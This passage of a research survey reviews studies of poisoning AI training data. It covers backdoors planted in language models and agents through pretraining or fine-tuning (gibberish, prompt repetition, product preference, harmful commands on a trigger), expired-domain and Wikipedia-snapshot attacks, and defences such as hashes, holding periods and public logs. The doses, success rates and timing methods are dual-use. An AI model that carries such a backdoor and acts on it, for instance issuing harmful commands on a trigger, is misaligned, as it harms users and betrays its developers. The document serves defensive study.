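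Carlini and colleagues chose ten target pictures for each test. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, all from domains that a buyer could have registered for a modest sum. The model mislabelled six of the ten pictures in the object test, and the safety filter misjudged about nine of the ten in the other. Earlier researchers had poisoned such models with datasets of 3 million images, but they assumed the attacker could also write the captions. Carlini and colleagues changed only the images, the only part that the new owner of an expired domain could change.

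A thousand images are 0.00025 per cent of the 408 million in LAION-400M (the paper's appendix misprints this as 0.000025 per cent). However, one training run covered all 20 targets, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 replaced images. The success rates are also rough, since six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. The model also trained on the whole dataset 32 times, whereas language models usually train on most of their web text once or a few times.

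### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining a chatbot, developers train it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning) and often train it to favour the better of two answers (preference training). A backdoor picked up from the web reaches users only if it survives these later stages.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models trained from scratch. (They are a different team from the two Zhang groups in earlier sections.) Their models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and each trained on 100 billion tokens. The team tried to teach four behaviours:

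- producing gibberish when a trigger is present
- repeating the user's prompt when a trigger is present, which could expose private instructions
- complying with harmful requests when a trigger is present
- preferring one product to its rival, or stating a false fact, with no trigger at all

At first, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, or 100 million tokens. Each model then went through clean instruction tuning and preference training, after which three of the four behaviours were still measurable. Some models answered every prompt containing the trigger with gibberish, but were as coherent as clean models when the trigger was absent.

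The backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests did not persist. An automated safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers, although the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent unsafe answers.

They tested smaller doses only for gibberish, because each dose required a new set of training runs. The effect was clear at 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, this experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of tokens mattered. In the Olmo 3 mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 59 million tokens to reach 0.001 per cent, but 1 million might still be enough if the number is what matters.

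### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the amount of text given by this ratio.

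They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data at random positions. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which made 72 models in all. The poison was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and the researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

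Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 100. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text each model produced with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The effect was similar across model sizes even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

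Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects of scale. A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The runs with half and double the usual amount of clean text separate dilution from model size, because the model stays the same size. These runs also gave similar results, so dilution seems to be weak over this range.

The researchers then tested a different backdoor, which made an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the model's pretraining from saved copies and varied the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also started from copies saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. About 4,100 poisoned examples,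 in four batches, produced a strong backdoor in each copy.

That is far more than 250, though the comparison is not exact. Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned examples when they are packed together in the same batch. The 250 figure is also a result for one simple behaviour, not a general threshold for language models.

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. In one set of tests, the number rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell.

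*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its tools. Again, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Near the threshold, the random seed determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and the usual measure of training progress did not reveal when it had. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about dilution than the GPT-3.5 Turbo test.

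Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic later training, and they say they have not demonstrated a successful attack from beginning to end. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviours would need more poison. They still argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to put the same number of documents. Their experiments support the claim that the same number is enough for larger models, but they did not measure how easily an attacker could place the documents.

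### A small shift in preference

Graf and colleagues studied an effect closer to advertising. They tried to make models prefer one company to its rival, using one pair each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers, and trained separate models for each pair. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

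The researchers scored each model by giving it pairs of answers that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and recording which answer it assigned the higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent. This test can detect a slight preference even in a model that would never recommend the company in conversation. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

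| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, models of every size shifted clearly towards the favoured company. Afterwards, at the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of that shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so a difference of one or two points between the larger models means little. These figures are for one layout of the poisoned text. With another layout, the largest model showed no shift after instruction tuning.

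### A backdoor in an AI agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a much more serious behaviour. Their agents carried out requests by issuing computer commands, and the backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 100 million tokens.

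Each model then went through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The backdoor survived all three stages. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one attempt included the harmful command. Against the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5 per cent with another.

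Scores for single attempts are lower, at 50.9 and 1.8 per cent. Which measure is more useful depends on the question. A single user who meets the trigger once faces something like the single-attempt rate, while an attacker who can wait for many encounters benefits from the repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 1.8 per cent chance, 32 attempts would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² = 44 per cent

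of prompts. The observed rate of 10.5 per cent is much lower, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

Agents trained on clean data never issued the command. Poisoned agents almost never issued it without the trigger, and they performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The results varied a good deal between random seeds. For the more effective trigger, the three models with 1.7 billion parameters scored between 24.4 and 83.5 per cent.

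Smaller doses were much less effective. With the weaker trigger, the researchers reduced the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. A 4-billion-parameter model then issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent in the matching run at the full dose. In separate tests with 250 documents, the rate was zero at all three model sizes.

### The doses in tokens

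Percentages are hard to compare between studies because the corpora differ so much in size, so the table below converts the published doses into tokens. It includes an experiment from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data. The experiment taught models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to associate a secret prompt with a secret response that never appeared in the training data.

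| Study | Training tokens | Published dose | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million | Three of four behaviours survived later training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | Gibberish survived later training |
| Souly and colleagues | 6–260 billion | 250 documents | 420,000 | Gibberish at every model size, before later training |
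| Graf and colleagues | 2.6–52 billion | 0.1% | 2.6–52 million | Preference shifted by 19–21 points, and by 1–7 after instruction tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | 2.6–52 billion | 0.001% | 26,000–520,000 | Preference shifted by 3–11 points, and by 2–4 after instruction tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million | Harmful command on 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, depending on the trigger |
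| Hu and colleagues | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, with the less effective trigger |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 5–10 billion | Under 0.005% | Under 250,000–500,000 | Secret response detectable |

Around half a million poisoned tokens were enough to make the models of Souly and colleagues reliably produce gibberish. A similar amount made the agent produce the harmful command on only about one prompt in seventy, even with 32 attempts at each. The behaviour the attacker wants therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of poisoned text, though later training could also explain part of the difference.

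The low dose in *Winter Soldier* is partly due to a sensitive test. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the right token was among the model's 20 most likely choices, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. A model can pass this test without giving the secret response in normal use. *Winter Soldier* also assumes that the person preparing the data knows the model's design and tokenizer, which someone posting spam on a hacked site would not normally know.

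Counting documents can be misleading too, because their lengths vary. The 250 documents that failed in the agent experiment contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. Comments that an outsider posts under an article are likely to be shorter still. Those that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the gibberish experiment. An attacker would need about 8,400 such comments to match the 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents. Nobody has shown whether a model responds to the number of documents or the number of tokens, because Souly and colleagues changed both together. An estimate of how many web pages an attacker must alter to get 250 documents into a corpus therefore assumes that a short comment works as well as a long document.

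### Damage without a trigger

The likeliest effect of data pollution, such as gambling spam, is some general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by corrupting a controlled share of the training tokens. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design, using the increase in perplexity on clean text:

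Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the corpus, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the corpus gets cleaner. Removing nine tenths of the poison removes 90 per cent of the damage if a is 1, and 99 per cent if a is 2.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if training reaches its best point on clean data and everything changes smoothly as poison is added. A small amount of poison moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Performance is flat at the best point, like the bottom of a bowl, so the damage grows with the square of that distance. The exponents in their training runs were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions fails in practice.

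The proposed explanation is that a training method that limits the influence of extreme examples also limits the influence of poison, but loses some useful information from rare examples. This trade-off can be calculated exactly in a simplified statistical model where the chance of an example larger than t is t to the power −q. In that model, damage is proportional to the amount of poison raised to an exponent, which is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second. The application to language models is still a hypothesis.

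These experiments used larger shares of poisoned data than the backdoor studies, and the corrupted text was not gambling spam. They are a rough guide to how polluted data affects a model, and nobody has used them to estimate how much hacked sites have harmed any existing model.

### Does later training remove the poison?

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors but barely affects others. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. They then trained one of these models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the behaviour the poison had taught.

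A similar explanation fits some of the other results. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor for harmful requests did not survive safety training that taught the model to refuse such requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training on examples of harmless behaviour deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in the agent experiment, nothing in the later training dealt with the trigger. The success rate for the more effective trigger was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

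The agent's rate was only 30.2 per cent straight after pretraining, ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent across three runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the later rise to the chat format used in their tests, which a newly pretrained model has not yet learned. A developer who checked for the backdoor at that stage might have seen little sign of it, although the model had already learned the association.

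The results on preferences don't fit this explanation as well. Graf and colleagues used general conversation and safety examples for instruction tuning, yet most of the shift disappeared in their larger models. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent shift after both instruction and preference training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A larger dose is unlikely to be the reason their shift lasted. They appear to have spread their 100 million tokens over 100 comparisons, or about 1 million each, while Graf and colleagues' largest model received up to 52 million for a single pair of companies. The two teams used different models, poisoned text and later training, and no experiment has tested which difference matters.

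### Are larger models easier to poison?

The studies' findings on model size appear to conflict. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents worked at every size. In the agent experiment, the success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat their prompts, but saw no clear pattern with size for the other behaviours.

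Part of the disagreement comes from the doses. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage of poison meant up to 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The next table instead compares models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens, calculated from the experiments' ratio of 40 training tokens per parameter. It uses the shifts measured before instruction tuning.

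| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000–284,000 | 65 million parameters | +9.5 | 709 million parameters | +11.1 |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million parameters | +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters | +11.2 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters | +18.6 | 709 million parameters | +17.6 |
| 5.2–6.0 million | 150 million parameters | +20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters | +18.7 |

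Three of the four pairs differ by less than two points, even though the larger model trained on about ten times as much text. This fits fairly well with the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The exception is the second row, where the smaller model shifted noticeably more.

The behaviour being taught is a more likely explanation for the rise with model size in the agent experiment than the dose or the scoring. Issuing a particular command in response to an unfamiliar request takes more skill than producing gibberish, and a larger model may be better at learning it. Even a small model can learn to produce gibberish, so a larger one has little room to do it better. The dose does not explain the rise, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. The scoring does not explain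 it either, because single-attempt rates for the more effective trigger also rose with size, from 0.7 to 10.9 to 50.9 per cent.

Additional runs by Hu and colleagues make the trend less certain. These runs used the less effective trigger and trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, plus the same 50,000 poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Prompts with the harmful command |
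|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |

The table is weak evidence that the number of documents alone doesn't determine success, since the rates differ, and that larger models aren't always easier to poison, since the last rate isn't the highest. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run, and the main experiment showed how much runs can differ.

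Later training also affects the comparison between model sizes. Before instruction tuning, size made little difference to the preferences that Graf and colleagues measured once doses were matched, but it made a considerable difference afterwards. Their test could detect slight leanings, which makes the small remaining effect in the larger models more convincing. But Souly and colleagues cite 2024 research by Hubinger and others in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though those researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

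For general damage, Halder and colleagues found that both *C* and *a* rose with model size among models at a similar stage of training. A higher *C* means more damage from heavy corruption, while a higher *a* means the damage shrinks faster as the share of poison falls. A larger model could therefore be damaged more than a small one by a badly polluted corpus and less by a nearly clean one.

None of these pretraining experiments comes close to the scale of the strongest commercial models. The largest used 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and even the open Olmo 3 mix contains about 23 times as much text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test larger models directly by adding harmless backdoors to their own training runs at several doses, then checking which ones still work when training is finished.

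## What can content hashes and delayed snapshots protect against?

Removing a backdoor after training is difficult, so it is better to keep altered files out of the training data. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. The maintainer of an index dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, which lets downloaders detect any that have changed. An organisation that takes snapshots of a site anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, can make malicious edits harder to time, or wait for volunteers to undo them before it publishes the snapshot.

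### How a hash check works

Suppose an index dataset includes a photograph from the museum's website. The check has three steps:

1. When the maintainer adds the photograph to the list, they compute a hash of the file and publish it beside the address and caption.
2. A downloader later fetches whatever the address serves and computes the hash of that file in the same way.
3. If the two hashes are identical, the downloader keeps the picture. If they differ, the downloader drops it.

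Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard method that turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing one. Hashes for the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 186 gigabytes, while a full download of the images took up 240 terabytes, according to the download program's PyPI page, *img2dataset*.

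The result depends on what has happened to the photograph:

| The museum's photograph | Do the hashes match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed it | Yes | The downloader keeps a genuine picture |
| The museum has resized it | No | The downloader drops a harmless picture |
| The domain has expired, and the new holder serves a different picture | No | The downloader drops a false picture |
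| An intruder had replaced it before the maintainer indexed it | Yes | The downloader keeps a false picture |

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the recorded file was genuine. If the museum's site had already been hacked when the maintainer visited, every downloader who ran the check would accept the intruder's picture. If the museum later restored the genuine photograph, the check would reject it.

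It also matters when the maintainer computes the hash. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe CommonPool, an index dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl releases going back to 2014, then downloaded the images. They include a SHA-256 hash for each image, which they call a safeguard against data poisoning. But if a domain in a 2014 crawl had changed hands before the download and the new holder had replaced an image, the hash would match the replacement, while the caption would still describe the original.

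### How much data does the check throw away?

Websites change their images for many ordinary reasons, and a cryptographic hash check rejects any changed image, even if the change is harmless. Carlini and colleagues measured how many images the check would remove from CC3M by comparing a copy of the images from 2018 with a fresh download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash as before. Enforcing the check in 2023 would have removed the other 1.8 million and left a third of the original dataset.

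Most of those 1.8 million images were probably still usable. Carlini and colleagues list cropping, resizing, re-encoding and replacement with a sharper version as typical harmless changes, though they did not count how often each occurred. They had also searched the same dataset for signs of an attack and found only the squatter's domain. The check would therefore have discarded many good images to remove a few bad ones, but it would also have stopped an attacker the search had missed.

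Hash checks can discard even more of a text dataset. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) describe an index of 122 million texts collected from the websites of German academic institutions between 2012 and 2025. Each text's identifier is a hash of its extracted wording. Their download tool fetches the page or PDF again, extracts the text and compares the hashes. In August 2026 they tried it on 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs. The middle row of this table combines the results for the two samples, weighted by their shares of the dataset.

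| Share of all records | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Still downloadable | 36% | 40% |
| Text at least 80% similar | 9% | 25% |
| Text exactly the same | 5% | 8% |

Many of the PDFs failed even though nobody had changed them. Of those that Idahl and colleagues could download, 56 per cent were byte-for-byte identical to the archived file. But only 36 per cent of these identical files produced the same text, because the software that reads text from page images does not always give the same output. A hash of the raw file would have matched for 23 per cent of all PDF records, almost three times as many as the hash of the text.

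For web pages, hashing the raw file is probably worse than hashing the main text. A page's code may change with every visit, for example when it includes the date or a new advertisement, even if the main text stays the same. Maintainers of text datasets therefore have to decide which changes matter before they choose what to hash.

The losses also grow with age. Idahl and colleagues could still download 75 per cent of the web pages from the June 2025 crawl, but only 19 per cent of those from February 2013. *DataComp*'s image addresses have held up fairly well. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that a crawl in April 2026 obtained a file from 76.1 per cent of the addresses it tried. A hash check could have kept at most that share, and presumably would have kept less.

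### Why not use a more tolerant hash?

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or slightly cropped copy has a hash identical or similar to the original's. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Checking images against them would keep many of the harmless images that a cryptographic hash rejects, and should also catch most accidental replacements, such as the squatter's advertisement in CC3M.

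Perceptual hashes tolerate ordinary changes to a picture, and an attacker who knows about the check can try to exploit that tolerance. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered pictures to fool these hashes. They conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack, because an attacker could prepare a poisoned picture that the hash treats as a copy of the original.

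Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model. In their simulation, they replaced each picture with an unrelated one, a change that a perceptual hash would probably have caught. An attacker who also had to pass the hash check might need more images or affect the model less. Carlini and colleagues list such tolerant checks as a subject for further research.

Making the test stricter also removes much of its benefit. Carlini and colleagues compared versions of LAION-400M and counted an image as changed if the similarity between its old and new CLIP embeddings was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By that standard, nearly half the images had changed within nine months.

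Text has the same problem. Accepting documents that are at least 80 per cent similar would have kept about three times as many of the German PDFs as requiring an exact match. But someone could add a sentence about a casino to the museum's long history page without bringing the similarity below 80 per cent.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them?

Before Carlini and colleagues told maintainers about the problem, only two of the ten datasets they studied, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, included cryptographic hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program, and the researchers found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset checked the hashes. The FaceScrub program did this automatically, but PubFig users had to run a separate script.

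After the disclosure, CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B gained hashes. LAION-5B previously had hashes of each address and caption, which would not reveal a change to the image. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that drops files whose hashes do not match. MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon's RefinedWeb, three collections from 2023 that they later added to their study, still had no hashes.

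LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-400M and LAION-5B, withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse images. The following August, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs of image links and captions (LAION, 2024). To clean the dataset, LAION reused image hashes it had computed in early 2023 in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues. It compared them with hashes of known illegal images supplied by child-protection organisations and removed the matching entries without opening any of the links. It removed a total of 2,236 links that matched lists of known images or addresses.

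Checking files against the lists does somewhat more than prove that a file is unchanged, because someone has already examined the listed files and judged them illegal. It would work against poisoned images only if someone had found and listed those too.

A hash protects only against changes made after the download it was computed from, and in these datasets that download was not always the first. Nobody had kept the original image files for LAION-400M, for example, so its hashes must come from a later download. An image that had already changed by then would pass the check.

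Carlini and colleagues say the LAION datasets use SHA-256, but LAION describes its hashes as MD5 and SHA-1. With MD5 or SHA-1, someone who prepares two different files can give them the same hash. But the buyer of an expired domain would have to match the hash of somebody else's photograph, and nobody has a practical way to do that.

Publishing hashes doesn't help unless the downloader checks images against them. According to its PyPI page, img2dataset computes a hash for every image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns that option on. The page recommends the option to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. DataComp's download instructions use img2dataset and do not mention the check. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that anyone who wants CommonPool must download the images from the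 web again, so each download is another opportunity for split-view poisoning. No one appears to have measured how many users turn the check on.

A maintainer can avoid the problem by storing the images and distributing copies. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for most large datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection of about 12 million images that its maintainers could store and distribute because they chose images they understood to be in the public domain. Idahl and colleagues published an index of their German texts instead of copies, partly because European law leaves it unclear whether they may redistribute the texts, so new index datasets are likely to keep appearing.

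### Is a missing check a real vulnerability?

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues published an objection with it. They said that the attack seemed to work only where standard integrity protection was missing, and that it therefore neither defeated an existing defence nor revealed a new kind of weakness.

Carlini and colleagues agreed that the protection was missing but replied that the same was true of every large dataset of the past decade. They compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database through a form. Programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection, but it remains a serious problem because they don't always do so. They also argued that maintainers have a reason not to enforce hashes, since doing so would reduce CC3M to a third of its size. LAION made hashes optional for LAION-400M because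 many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

The reviewers have a point about novelty, since file hashes are an old, well-understood tool. The reply is stronger on the practical question, because logs of real downloads support the claim that people were exposed. It slightly overstates the case, though, because CommonPool came with image hashes in 2023. The objection also applies only to split-view poisoning. In frontrunning poisoning, the maintainer stores the already altered page, so a hash offers no protection.

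### Malicious edits and Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live pages for training data. It publishes snapshots instead, usually twice a month for the English edition, and dataset makers use those. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they do, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently.

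Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict fairly accurately when the process would reach a given article. To estimate how often an attack would succeed, they studied public records of English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022, without making any edits themselves. They identified corrections by standard phrases in editors' comments and measured how long the edit before each correction had lasted.

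A malicious edit reaches the snapshot if it is still in place when the article is copied. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles. Where the time of copying was uncertain, they made the assumption less favourable to the attacker.

The estimate is conservative about timing, but it does not account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast a person can edit or for blocked accounts. Carlini and colleagues accept that these protections would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5 per cent. The estimate also assumes one attempt per article, though a determined attacker could try again. It is therefore best read as a rough success rate for a single edit, not as a prediction of how much of Wikipedia someone could alter.

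The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions change less between snapshots, which makes the process more predictable.

How much this matters depends on the model. Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. A multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04 per cent of the Olmo 3 training mix, but experiments have created backdoors by poisoning far smaller shares of a corpus.

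### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to the way Wikipedia takes its snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who can't predict when the process will reach an article has to keep the bad version in place the whole time. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on English Wikipedia. If the process were spread over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single edit would be

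1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90 per cent

This leaves about 10 per cent exposed, more than the 6.5 per cent that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the existing system. The difference does not mean that random order would make matters worse, because the 6.5 per cent counts uncertain cases as failures for the attacker, whereas the 10 per cent is a simple average. The researchers did not calculate both situations in the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

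The second change is a holding period. Wikipedia would copy each article as before but wait before publishing the snapshot, and meanwhile apply corrections from trusted editors to the stored copy. It would have to ignore other people's changes, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. In the edit record, about 50 per cent of corrections came within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the uncorrected share from about 50 to 10 per cent.

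These calculations cover only vandalism that somebody eventually noticed. A false but plausible sentence that nobody corrected would not appear in the record of corrections and would survive any holding period. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or use several accounts to restore removed edits. Both defenses would probably work best against crude vandalism.

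Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There seems to be no public record of the foundation changing its snapshot process as a result. In May 2025, government security agencies were still recommending both measures to "collectors such as Wikipedia", which suggests they did not know of any change but doesn't rule one out.

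### Why this does not carry over to Common Crawl

A holding period works on Wikipedia because volunteers are already looking for bad edits and usually find them quickly. Common Crawl has no editors, so if an intruder altered the museum's page the day before the crawler visited, nobody would send Common Crawl a correction, however long it waited before releasing the crawl.

Random timing would not help much either. A Wikipedia vandal has minutes or hours before the edit is reverted, but an intruder may control a hacked site for months, and the new owner of an expired domain can keep it for as long as they pay the fee. These attackers don't need to know when the crawler will come. A delay would have to outlast their control of the page, which could mean holding back a crawl for a year or more.

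Common Crawl's records do contain checksums. Its archives use WARC, the standard file format for web crawls, which can store a hash of each response alongside the response. Users can check this hash to see whether a record has been damaged since the crawl. The hash doesn't show that the page was genuine when the crawler visited, and someone able to alter the archive could also replace the hash, which users could detect only with a separate trusted copy.

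Comparing hashes from different crawls shows that a page has changed, but pages change all the time. In the German collection, which has about two crawls a year, 68 per cent of the distinct web texts appeared in only one crawl. A new hash alone is therefore a very poor sign of tampering.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that users of general crawls could look for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites instead of one. For text, this check could favour the wrong material, because the BadIIS operation controlled more than 1,800 servers and could have put the same casino advertisement on all of them, while the museum's account of local history may exist on no other site. Carlini and colleagues did not test the idea and leave the details to future work.

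### Public logs

These checks assume that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the list. Someone who broke into the maintainer's account could replace both an address and its hash, or send a chosen victim a different list from the one most users get, and each downloader's check would still succeed.

Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of every address, caption and hash in a dataset. The idea is based on certificate transparency, which publicly logs the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, so that anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. A dataset log would let users confirm that they had all received the same list, and let outsiders look for wrong captions and expired domains. The researchers also suggest logging download programs, so that nobody could secretly give one user a modified version. No major training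 dataset appears to have such a log.

A permanent public record could conflict with the need to remove entries. LAION had to delete links to suspected illegal images, and it removed tens of millions of harmless entries at the same time to avoid revealing which ones were suspect. If a public log had listed every address, anyone could still have found the links. A log containing only hashes would reduce that risk, but outsiders could no longer use it to find expired domains.

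### Official guidance

The main official guidance on these attacks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its advice is not binding.

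The agencies' advice depends on the kind of dataset:

| Dataset | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Index datasets, such as LAION-2B | Maintainers publish hashes of the raw files, download them again periodically and review or remove anything that has changed. Users drop files that fail the hash check. |
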